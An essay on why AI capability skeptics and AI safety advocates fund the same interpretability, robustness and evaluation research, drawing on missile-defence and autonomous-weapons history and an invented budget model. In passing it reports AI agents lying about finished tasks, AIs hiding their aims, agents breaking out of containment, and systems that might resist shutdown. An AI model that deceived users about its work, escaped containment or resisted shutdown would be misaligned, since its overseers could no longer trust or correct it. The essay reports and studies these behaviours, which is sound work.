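# When AI capability skeptics and AI safety advocates back the same research for opposite reasons

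## How people can want the same research for opposite reasons

Interpretability researchers study why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces the outputs it does, robustness researchers study whether it keeps working when conditions change, and evaluation researchers study what it can do. Two groups who disagree deeply about AI have both asked for more of this work, and funding and some laws have followed. One group doubts that AI systems can do what their developers and test scores suggest, while the other fears what the systems will be able to do.

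A shared priority is a line of research that both groups want for different reasons, and a group's rationale is the reason it gives for wanting that research. Cooperating on this basis is strange because each side tends to expect the results to support its view over the other's. It can still work, within limits that are fairly clear from some simple arithmetic.

### Skeptics and safety advocates

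A capability skeptic holds that AI systems can do less, or do it less reliably, than tests and developers suggest, or that their effects on the world will come slowly. One of the best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 papers of new mathematics by an unreleased AI model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) allowed that the system might be a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do), but said it might also have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answers. Marcus thought outsiders could not tell which was true because OpenAI had disclosed so little about its procedure and failure rate. Other skeptics criticize the broader story told about AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI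 as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream of machines becoming superintelligent and acquiring their own goals still shapes public debate.

Safety advocates believe that AI systems are, or soon will be, capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, and they want work done to prevent it. In 2025, the British magazine Prospect reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had told the New York Times that "we're catching our AIs lying" and that the AIs very probably knew that what they were saying was false. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants academics to press AI companies to pace their progress, solve alignment (the problem of training AIs to behave as people want and expect) and prevent "a catastrophe for our whole civilization" (*The Mathocalypse*,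 2026).

Few people fit either label neatly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Readers often take the pair for skeptics, but they reject the label. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complained that their view counts as skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and said, "We're not AI skeptics." They are still capability skeptics by the last part of the definition, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly regardless of progress in the laboratory.

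In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people behind *AI 2027* in a statement published in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which holds that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. The safety advocates conceded in turn that even at the end of 2029, AI systems might be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A later reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes much of their essay but grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

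Some people hold both positions at once, since a person can think a technology is overrated and still not trust the people building it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another large AI developer, and published a warning about the industry. In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do any time soon, but found the account of dangerous thinking inside two leading companies plausible and disconcerting.

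A single scale from skeptic to believer therefore leaves out part of what people think. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots views on two axes: how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks (regulation, habits, organizations) between a capable system and its effects. One corner contains the many heads of AI companies who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. It also contains some of the industry's strongest critics, because they too treat growing capability as almost all that matters. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner for people who take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

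### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

AI has overtaken many skeptical forecasts. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), within ten days in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that if skeptical computer scientists had been asked twenty years ago when to panic, they would have named AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and then AIs solving the Clay Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Those things have now happened. Aaronson has little patience with critics who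 respond to each such event by naming a new one that would really impress them.

In the November 2025 statement, both sides expected that AIs would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029, although the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed. For mathematics, at least, that forecast proved wrong after about a year.

People still disagree about how reliable AI systems are, how well test results carry over to real work, and how quickly AI will be adopted. The worry about reliability is that a system can do well on average but still make rare errors far worse than any human would. On the step from tests to real work, Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where a checker can verify success and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers unambiguously. This kind of task matters for AI research,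 but the result is only a first one, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with improved models. Models are improving too fast for anyone to rely on the result for long.

The skeptics' case is strongest on adoption. A product can reach hundreds of millions of people quickly without changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are old now, but the argument behind them does not depend on any particular model. In their later guide, they argue that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change readers' views much. Evidence about capability can therefore hardly test their position, and only evidence about use can. Lee Vinsel, who writes on the history of technology, told a gathering of historians in November 2026 that people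 are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Even Aaronson, who regards the October mathematics as momentous, knew of no direct practical use for it yet, though he expected uses to follow once mathematicians had understood the ideas.

### A different quarrel, over present harms

Skeptics and safety advocates disagree about what AI can do, and how soon. People often confuse this with another divide in the same community, over which harms deserve attention first. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes that second divide as a fuzzy split between scholars who work on discernible near-term problems, such as algorithmic bias and facial recognition, and scholars who work on more uncertain long-term ones, up to threats to the survival of societies.

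Skepticism about AI's capabilities overlaps with concern about its current harms, because someone who thinks AI systems are weak has little cause to fear that they will take over and plenty of cause to worry about hospitals and welfare offices that trust them today. But a person may also think AI extremely capable and worry most about surveillance, which improves as AI does. Marcus complained that Coxon's warning exaggerated what AI would do soon and included too little about current harms, and either complaint could be valid without the other. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, adds people motivated by revenue and people motivated by national security. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, also describes a range of competing voices rather than two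 sides.

### What each camp wants from the research

Interpretability research studies an AI system's internal workings or behaviour to explain why it produces its outputs. Skeptics value it as a way to find out that a system is worse than it looks, as in a case that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of the inputs during training had been whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. The model was in effect relying on diagnoses that physicians had already made, and that information was missing when the tool was used before a diagnosis. Errors like this are hard to spot in a complex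 model with hundreds of inputs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect better interpretability and auditing methods to catch more of them.

Safety advocates are more concerned about a system that is more capable than it looks or has aims it does not show. If an AI can lie, its answers are poor evidence of its intentions, and so are tests that only record those answers. The Asterisk statement, written by people from both camps, predicts that AIs on the current path will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. It calls for investment in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. The safety advocates who co-wrote it consider this urgent because they expect other means of control to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but put more weight on those other means.

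Robustness is how well a system keeps working on unusual, shifted or deliberately hostile inputs. To a skeptic, robustness separates a product from a demonstration. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned within hours to beat any human at chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because every round of practice happened on real roads, where errors can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor call this pattern a capability-reliability gap and think it has also held back AI agents for much more routine jobs, such as customer service. More research on robustness would close the gap or show how wide it still is.

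Safety advocates care about the same property because a single failure by a powerful system could do serious harm. A model that behaves well in training may later face a situation unlike anything it trained on, or a person trying to use it for harm. Good average performance is little reassurance in either case. Safety advocates are therefore interested in the science of generalization, the study of how behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others.

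Evaluation is systematic testing of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, and how it tends to behave. Skeptics want it largely because they distrust existing tests. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law. The exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and leaves out most of what lawyers do. They call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. They add that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. They propose building the application and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions, though this is expensive.

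Safety advocates see evaluation more as an alarm. The *AI 2027* group accepts that benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) overstate real-world usefulness, but thinks some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. They expect progress to accelerate dramatically once that happens. They want independent auditors to test models both during training and at the end, so that no company reaches that point in secret. Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning of AI that improves itself, but they have a different model of progress and so disagree about which tests would give that warning.

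A footnote to the Asterisk statement describes an AI agent that sets out to book a flight, gets distracted by the website, fails, and then lies that it has finished the job. A skeptic sees an assistant not worth paying for, while a safety advocate sees an AI deceiving its user about what it did. Stix and Maas asked in 2021 whether the failures of present systems are small-scale proof of the difficulties that more advanced ones will bring, or whether that is an unwarranted extrapolation. The skeptic and the safety advocate can disagree completely on that question and still both want the agent studied.

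### Agreement without agreed reasons

Cass Sunstein, a US legal scholar, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues that judges who disagree about justice can still decide cases together because they agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein suggests that such agreements also play a large role in democratic discussion and many other parts of social life.

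Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, describes a second kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires. Constitution-makers depend on this kind of agreement. Courts usually work out the particulars of a constitution over time, but no comparable institution does this for "AI safety." Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed that everyone says they support AI safety, but that the term's meaning depends on the speaker.

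The political philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus. As Stix and Maas summarize it, people with different and apparently inconsistent moral doctrines can converge on particular principles of justice that support a shared political community. Sunstein's judges need less agreement, because they can share a verdict without agreeing on the principles behind it.

Stix and Maas brought these ideas to AI policy. They argue that an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least in the time available, and a practical problem is urgent. They proposed that the near-term and long-term camps work together in four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, regulation of military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from opaque systems that steer what they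 see and think. Scholars could support the same work for different reasons. For example, one might want publication norms out of fear that criminals will gain new tools, and another out of fear that very advanced AI will eventually be developed openly.

They expected policymakers to hear one community with a coherent set of proposals, instead of the rival interest groups they might hear now. They also expected that the resulting rules need not assume further AI progress or become obsolete if it happens. This second benefit matters a good deal to skeptics and safety advocates because they disagree about whether AI will advance further.

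Their historical evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s as a community that arguably suffered from a public feud. They also cite two communities that gained from cooperation, the biologists who set rules for recombinant DNA in 1975 and the scientists who pressed for arms control over missile defence. They do not examine an alliance that formed and then went wrong. They do concede three weaknesses in their proposal.

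The agreement may be brittle. People who never examined their disagreement do not know how far it extends, so they cannot tell which future question will split them. The agreement may also end discussion too early, since two camps that settle quickly on one policy might have found another that both preferred if they had kept arguing. And it may be vague. Agreeing that developers should ensure responsible development commits people to much less than agreeing on a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas call such vague agreement the worst of both worlds, because it discourages open argument about principles without producing any policy.

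The brittleness of this kind of agreement matters more when the two sides disagree about capability. Moral disagreements can last for centuries, but a disagreement about what AI will be able to do in three years will be settled by then, and at least one side may lose its reason for supporting the research.

### An invented budget

An invented example makes the limits easier to see. Suppose a government will fund a research programme only if skeptics and safety advocates both support it. The programme has two projects. Project A checks AI systems already in use. Project B develops ways to detect hidden aims in stronger systems. If either camp refuses, the money goes to the best other use. Each camp puts these values on a unit of money:

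| Use of the money | Skeptics | Safety advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project A (checking deployed systems) | 8 | 2 |
| Project B (detecting hidden aims) | 1 | 9 |
| Best other use | 4 | 4 |

Let *a* be the share of the budget that goes to project A. For skeptics, an average unit spent on the programme is worth 8*a* + 1(1 − *a*), or 1 + 7*a*. That beats the alternative, worth 4, only if *a* is more than 3/7, about 43%. For safety advocates, the average unit is worth 2*a* + 9(1 − *a*), or 9 − 7*a*, which beats 4 only if *a* is less than 5/7, about 71%. Both camps prefer the programme only when project A gets between 3/7 and 5/7 of the money. At 4/7, the average unit is worth 5 to each camp.

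The two values add up to 10 at every split, so whatever one camp gains from a change in the split, the other loses. The camps can therefore agree to have a programme and still disagree about what goes in it. Suppose the agreement says only "AI evaluation" and leaves the split to an official, who puts 80% into project A. Skeptics now get 6.6 and safety advocates get 3.4, which is less than the advocates would have had from the alternative. The programme is still called "AI evaluation", but the advocates would have done better to refuse it. A change in what people do under a priority's name is a distortion if it leaves at least one camp without what it wanted.

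A change in beliefs can also move the limits. Suppose an incident persuades skeptics that hidden aims are a practical problem, and they come to value project B at 5. The programme is now worth 5 + 3*a* to them, which is more than 4 at any split. They no longer have a lower limit, so project A's acceptable share ranges from 0 to 5/7.

With the other original numbers unchanged, safety advocates would value project A at 0 if they decided that the next systems will be so unlike today's that they learn nothing from checking today's. The programme would then be worth 9 − 9*a* to them, and they would support it only if *a* were below 5/9, about 56%. The range would shrink from 29 percentage points to 13. A better alternative use of the money would also narrow the range. If that alternative were worth 5 to both camps, the original range would shrink to the single point 4/7, where neither camp would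 gain by choosing the programme.

Real camps do not know their own numbers this well, and one piece of research may serve both, which makes a bargain easier. For example, a method that uncovers a misleading input in a hospital tool might also help uncover a hidden aim. The arithmetic also works only if the camps have thought of every project worth funding. If they never discuss why they want the work, they may miss a project C worth 7 to each, which is the early closure that Stix and Maas warned about.

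There are no such numbers for actual alliances, from missile defence in the 1980s to a US national security research programme in 2026, but the outcome depends on the same things: what each side wanted from the work, what governments, funders and researchers then did under its name, who gained from it, including people in neither camp, and whether the alliance lasted once the money had arrived and the evidence about AI had changed.

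## Weapons said to be too unreliable and too effective

In two disputes over weapons, some critics doubted that the technology would work, and others feared what would happen if it did. In the 1980s, some opponents of a planned US missile shield thought that nobody could ever trust its software, while others feared that even a partly working shield would make nuclear war more likely. From about 2009, some opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one, argued that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. Others feared that the machines would kill too cheaply and too well. Critics in both disputes mostly wanted to stop or restrict the technology, and the government answered them with research on reliability.

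### A shield that nobody could test

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Its computers would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit. The Pentagon convened a panel on this battle-management software. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from the panel in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays, which appeared as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

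Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and told The New York Times (1985) that he had no "objections to weapons development in general." His case starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test some points and trust the ones in between. A large program has an enormous number of separate states, and a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, so the program can pass every test and fail on the next input. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, releasing a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management and fixing the rest as users run into them.

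A missile shield would rule out this way of coping. Its programmers would have to write rules for recognizing missiles and decoys that the Soviet Union could change on the day of battle. They could not test the system under realistic conditions, since that would take a nuclear attack. They also could not repair it in use. Parnas described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, but a missile war would be over in about an hour. The system would also have to keep working after the enemy had destroyed some unknown part of it. SDI lacked all the conditions under which Parnas had seen software survive such damage: failures that were predictable and independent of each other, spare capacity, and deadlines that could be missed without lasting harm.

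Parnas did not expect research to help enough. Better programming methods reduce errors, but they depend on experience with similar systems, and nobody had any. The artificial intelligence of the time copied rules from human experts, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematicians could prove programs correct, but the proofs he had seen were for programs well under 500 lines long. Proof tools have improved enormously since then, which weakens this part of his argument. But a proof still shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an attack whose details the enemy would choose.

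Parnas concluded that the shield's builders would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded," but he did not claim to know that it would fail.

### A shield that half worked

The arms-control argument against missile defences was older. Stix and Maas describe how scientists in the 1950s and 1960s united against these defences because they thought they would undermine nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate. The scientists persuaded officials and kept up links with Soviet scientists. Their work helped make possible the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

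A missile shield that is nearly useless for defence can still be valuable for a first strike. Suppose two countries have 10,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 1,000. If the other country attacks with everything, 9,000 warheads get through and the shield saves almost nobody. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 90% of the other side's warheads on the ground, only 1,000 are left for retaliation, and the shield can stop them all. The country without a shield therefore has reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis before it loses them.

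In public, the two arguments complemented each other. Parnas gave a reason to think the shield would always be incomplete, and the arms controllers explained why an incomplete shield could be worse than none. In 1985 and 1986, thousands of scientists signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. The pledge made both points, stating that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was not feasible and that a more limited one would speed up the arms race.

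The two objections to the missile shield don't fit together well. Someone who expects its software to fail in the first minutes of a war has little reason to fear that it will stop a retaliatory strike. The objections can be partly reconciled because military planners assume the worst. Soviet planners had to allow for the shield working even if American planners couldn't rely on it, so it might still have frightened the Soviets.

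That does not help decide what research to fund. Suppose the shield in the example could at first stop only 100 warheads, and better software raised this to 1,000. It would still be nearly useless against a full attack. Parnas's complaint would be somewhat weaker, but the arms controllers' would be much stronger, because the shield could now stop the whole retaliation.

### What the defenders replied, and where the money went

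John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence," wrote two short notes on the dispute. In *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he quoted a report in the journal Science that Parnas's resignation had revealed a controversy among computer scientists over the programme's feasibility. In *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he replied that "no law of computer science" prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs, and he declined to judge the sensors and weapons. I think this is correct, but it answers only part of Parnas's case, which relied more on what nobody could know about the enemy than on complexity.

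The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, reported at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if designers built the whole system around it, with groups of weapons acting largely on their own instead of under one central program. Smaller, more independent pieces are easier to test. This position conceded a good deal to Parnas, and the panel also criticized the programme's contractors for leaving software until last. Other defenders argued that the shield did not have to be perfect, because one that stopped some missiles would leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack could succeed. They were lowering the standard Parnas had set, but they were also defending the kind of shield that worried the arms controllers.

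Both sides of the software debate agreed that the programme needed a dedicated national test bed, and the Pentagon built one, a network of computer simulations run from Colorado. The test bed could expose many errors, but its simulated attacks contained only the decoys and tactics that its programmers had thought of, so it could not provide the realistic test that Parnas had said was missing. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, still saw a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war.

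The alliance of critics held largely because they all wanted the government not to build the shield, and they never had to divide a budget. The government did not build it. By 1991, the programme's aim had shrunk to stopping limited or accidental attacks, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the office that ran it. By then the government had spent about $30 billion. The critics can take only part of the credit, since the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime. In 2002, the United States withdrew from the treaty the arms controllers had wanted to preserve.

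Parnas's last essay was about the research money. Some skeptics had told him that they knew the software could not be built, but that the project should continue because it might fund some good research. Parnas asked whether this was honest, given that the public was paying in the hope of getting a shield, and argued that the project would not produce good research anyway. In his experience, the officials who chose projects could not judge them, and the SDI office was too busy promoting its programme to try. Every member of his panel stood to profit if the work continued. He wanted scientists and engineers to manage any worthwhile research separately. This essay is weaker than the ones on software because it relies on personal experience and gives no figures. The other scientists' pledge shows that he was not alone in turning the money down.

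### Machines that cannot judge, and machines that kill too well

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, and Sharkey argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that machines lacked three things they would need to do this. Their sensors could not recognize people well enough. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, because the law defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. And machines lacked the common sense to interpret what people on a battlefield are doing. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2012, which weakens the point about sensors. But better sensors do not supply the missing definition, which is the same kind of problem as Parnas's missing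 specification.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, worried that autonomous weapons would be too effective. In July 2015, the institute published an open letter on the weapons, which thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. The letter compared them to Kalashnikov rifles, arguing that they need no rare materials, unlike nuclear weapons, so many countries could mass-produce them and they would soon reach terrorists and dictators. In 2017, Russell and the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones work perfectly, recognizing their victims' faces and killing them.

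Russell's main concern was scale. If each drone didn't need its own operator, a small group could launch a million of them.

The two camps' concerns overlapped. Sharkey also worried that robots would make wars easier to start, a fear that appears in the 2015 letter too. But they had different reasons for asking for human control over the use of force. Sharkey wanted a human to supply judgment that the machine lacked, while Russell also wanted one to limit how many people a single attacker could kill. Suppose an officer approves a category of target, and a thousand accurate drones then find and attack everything in it. If tests show that the drones classify people as well as soldiers do, that answers much of Sharkey's complaint about distinction but not Russell's complaint about scale.

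### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that critics should compare machines with real soldiers, who do not follow the laws of war perfectly. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's medical service, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines serving in Iraq agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth reported mistreating non-combatants. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can wait for more certainty before firing because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it.

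Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that would sit between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon. Programmers would write the prohibitions of the laws of war and the orders for a mission as explicit constraints. The governor would block a shot unless the orders required it and no prohibition applied, and would then look for the weapon and firing position that endangered the fewest civilians. These rules depend on the robot classifying the target correctly. If it mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the governor will apply the rules for fighters to the farmer. Arkin accepted that much research remained, and he supported a moratorium on using such weapons until they could meet the standard.

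This answers the reliability objection well by turning "machines cannot do this" into a research goal, which is to do better than soldiers. A recent version of the objection shows the strength of this comparison. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and Ramos authorized the shooting. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that a human must keep the decision to kill, because AI "computes; it does not judge." But a well-supported human made that mistake, and Ramos allows that an AI system flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos also limits the objection to close ground combat, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

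Arkin's answer doesn't address scale. Suppose that soldiers attack the wrong person in 10% of engagements and robots do so in 2%. An army that fights 1,000 engagements with soldiers attacks 100 wrong people, but if cheap robots lead it to fight 10,000, it attacks 200. A government that wants to kill civilians can also leave out the governor and keep the better target recognition, so the research that Arkin proposed would make the weapons in Russell's film more accurate.

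### Testing as a way in

On November 21, 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the first US policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch had published its first major report calling for a ban two days earlier, so the organized campaign is very unlikely to have produced the directive. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want reliable weapons, since a machine that picks the wrong target may kill American troops.

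In *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the Department of Defense required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The first item under that clause requires realistic testing and rigorous verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification, and that the specification suits the job), which made human control partly a matter of engineering. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the directive's list of possible causes of failure, which includes jamming, decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unanticipated battlefield situations. Parnas had worried about much the same problems, but the directive treated them as conditions to test for.

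The directive requires developers of certain autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that this phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. One person interviewed by Breaking Defense (2023) thought the Pentagon's January 2023 revision of the directive was meant to "give a green light" to commanders and project managers, because they could now see what criteria they had to satisfy.

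It is hard to know how demanding the review is, and outsiders cannot tell whether the rule has stopped a bad weapon, improved one, or had no effect. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can waive it "in cases of urgent military need." When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the process, the Pentagon declined to comment on any particular weapon.

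The pressure since then has been toward faster deployment. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The stated reason is that AI's capabilities are changing quickly. Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former marine, wrote to the defense secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to incidents that harm American troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries, and that enemies might trigger them deliberately. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

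A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June 2026 openly combines the two aims. It would write the directive's review into law, set testing criteria, and create a record of failures and near misses, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If both proposals passed, the skeptics would get a stronger testing requirement, but the office would have far fewer people to carry it out.

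Those worried about scale have got less of what they wanted. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" rapidly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for its initial operations, although a new command needs approval from Congress. The 2015 letter warned about cheap weapons in large numbers. This outcome distorts what the two camps wanted from human control, since the demand for reliability survives as a testing rule but the demand to limit numbers has disappeared.

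### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. They still have not agreed on a definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Decisions require consensus, so any country can block them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States. The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while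 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for a 14th year of talking about the issue while the weapons "enable atrocities."

Campaigners who began by doubting machine judgment and campaigners who feared mass killing still ask for the same treaty. Their disagreement about capability has not split them, partly because no government has offered a treaty that would satisfy only one camp. The main military powers have instead wanted fewer restrictions. Activists say armed drones that strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

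### Objections that research can answer

When critics say a weapon does not work, a government that wants it can pay to fix it. SDI got a test bed, Arkin got a research agenda, and Directive 3000.09 made testing a step toward deployment. If such research fails, the skeptics were right, though officials may deploy the weapon anyway. If it succeeds, the skeptics lose their objection, and the people who feared an effective weapon are worse off than before. Military funding of interpretability and robustness carries the same risk.

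Skeptics can avoid this by arguing that no research could fix the fault. Parnas pointed to facts that only the enemy could know, and Ramos separates judgment from computation. But such claims are hard to prove, and they tend to narrow as machines improve. Sharkey's doubts about sensors are weaker now, and Ramos already makes exceptions for the air and the sea.

Safety advocates need a limit that still applies after a system passes its tests. The Senate committee's draft would set one by prohibiting the use of AI and autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however accurate they become. Skeptics can support this ban because they distrust the systems, and so can safety advocates who think the systems are reliable.

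## Robustness, from the 2015 open letter to federal grants

In January 2015, AI researchers who disagreed about where their field was heading jointly asked for more research. This was a milder request than that of the critics of missile defence and autonomous weapons, who mostly wanted governments to stop something. About 70 people had just attended a three-day conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the institute kept reporters away so that people could speak candidly. The institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended work on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial," and did not mention superintelligence. More than 8,000 people signed it.

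A longer paper with the same title (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gave the details. It did mention superintelligence, after several pages on self-driving cars, computer security and unemployment.

### Four headings, each used twice

The paper sorts technical work on robustness by how a system can fail. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity concerns whether those were the right requirements. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation. Control is people's ability to correct a system once it is running. All four headings appear in both the short-term and long-term lists of priorities.

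| Heading | Short-term work | Long-term work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Proving that safety-critical software, as in self-driving cars, meets its specification | Proving things about systems that repeatedly rewrite themselves |
| Validity | Writing requirements that capture what people want | Predicting how learned concepts carry over to radically new situations |
| Security | Protecting AI systems from cyberattack | Containing an AI system that may itself behave badly |
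| Control | Handing control of a vehicle back to a human | Designing systems that will not resist a shutdown |

A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ." The system can still go wrong if φ is false in the real world or ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by repeatedly dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again, so the requirement should have been a clean floor instead.

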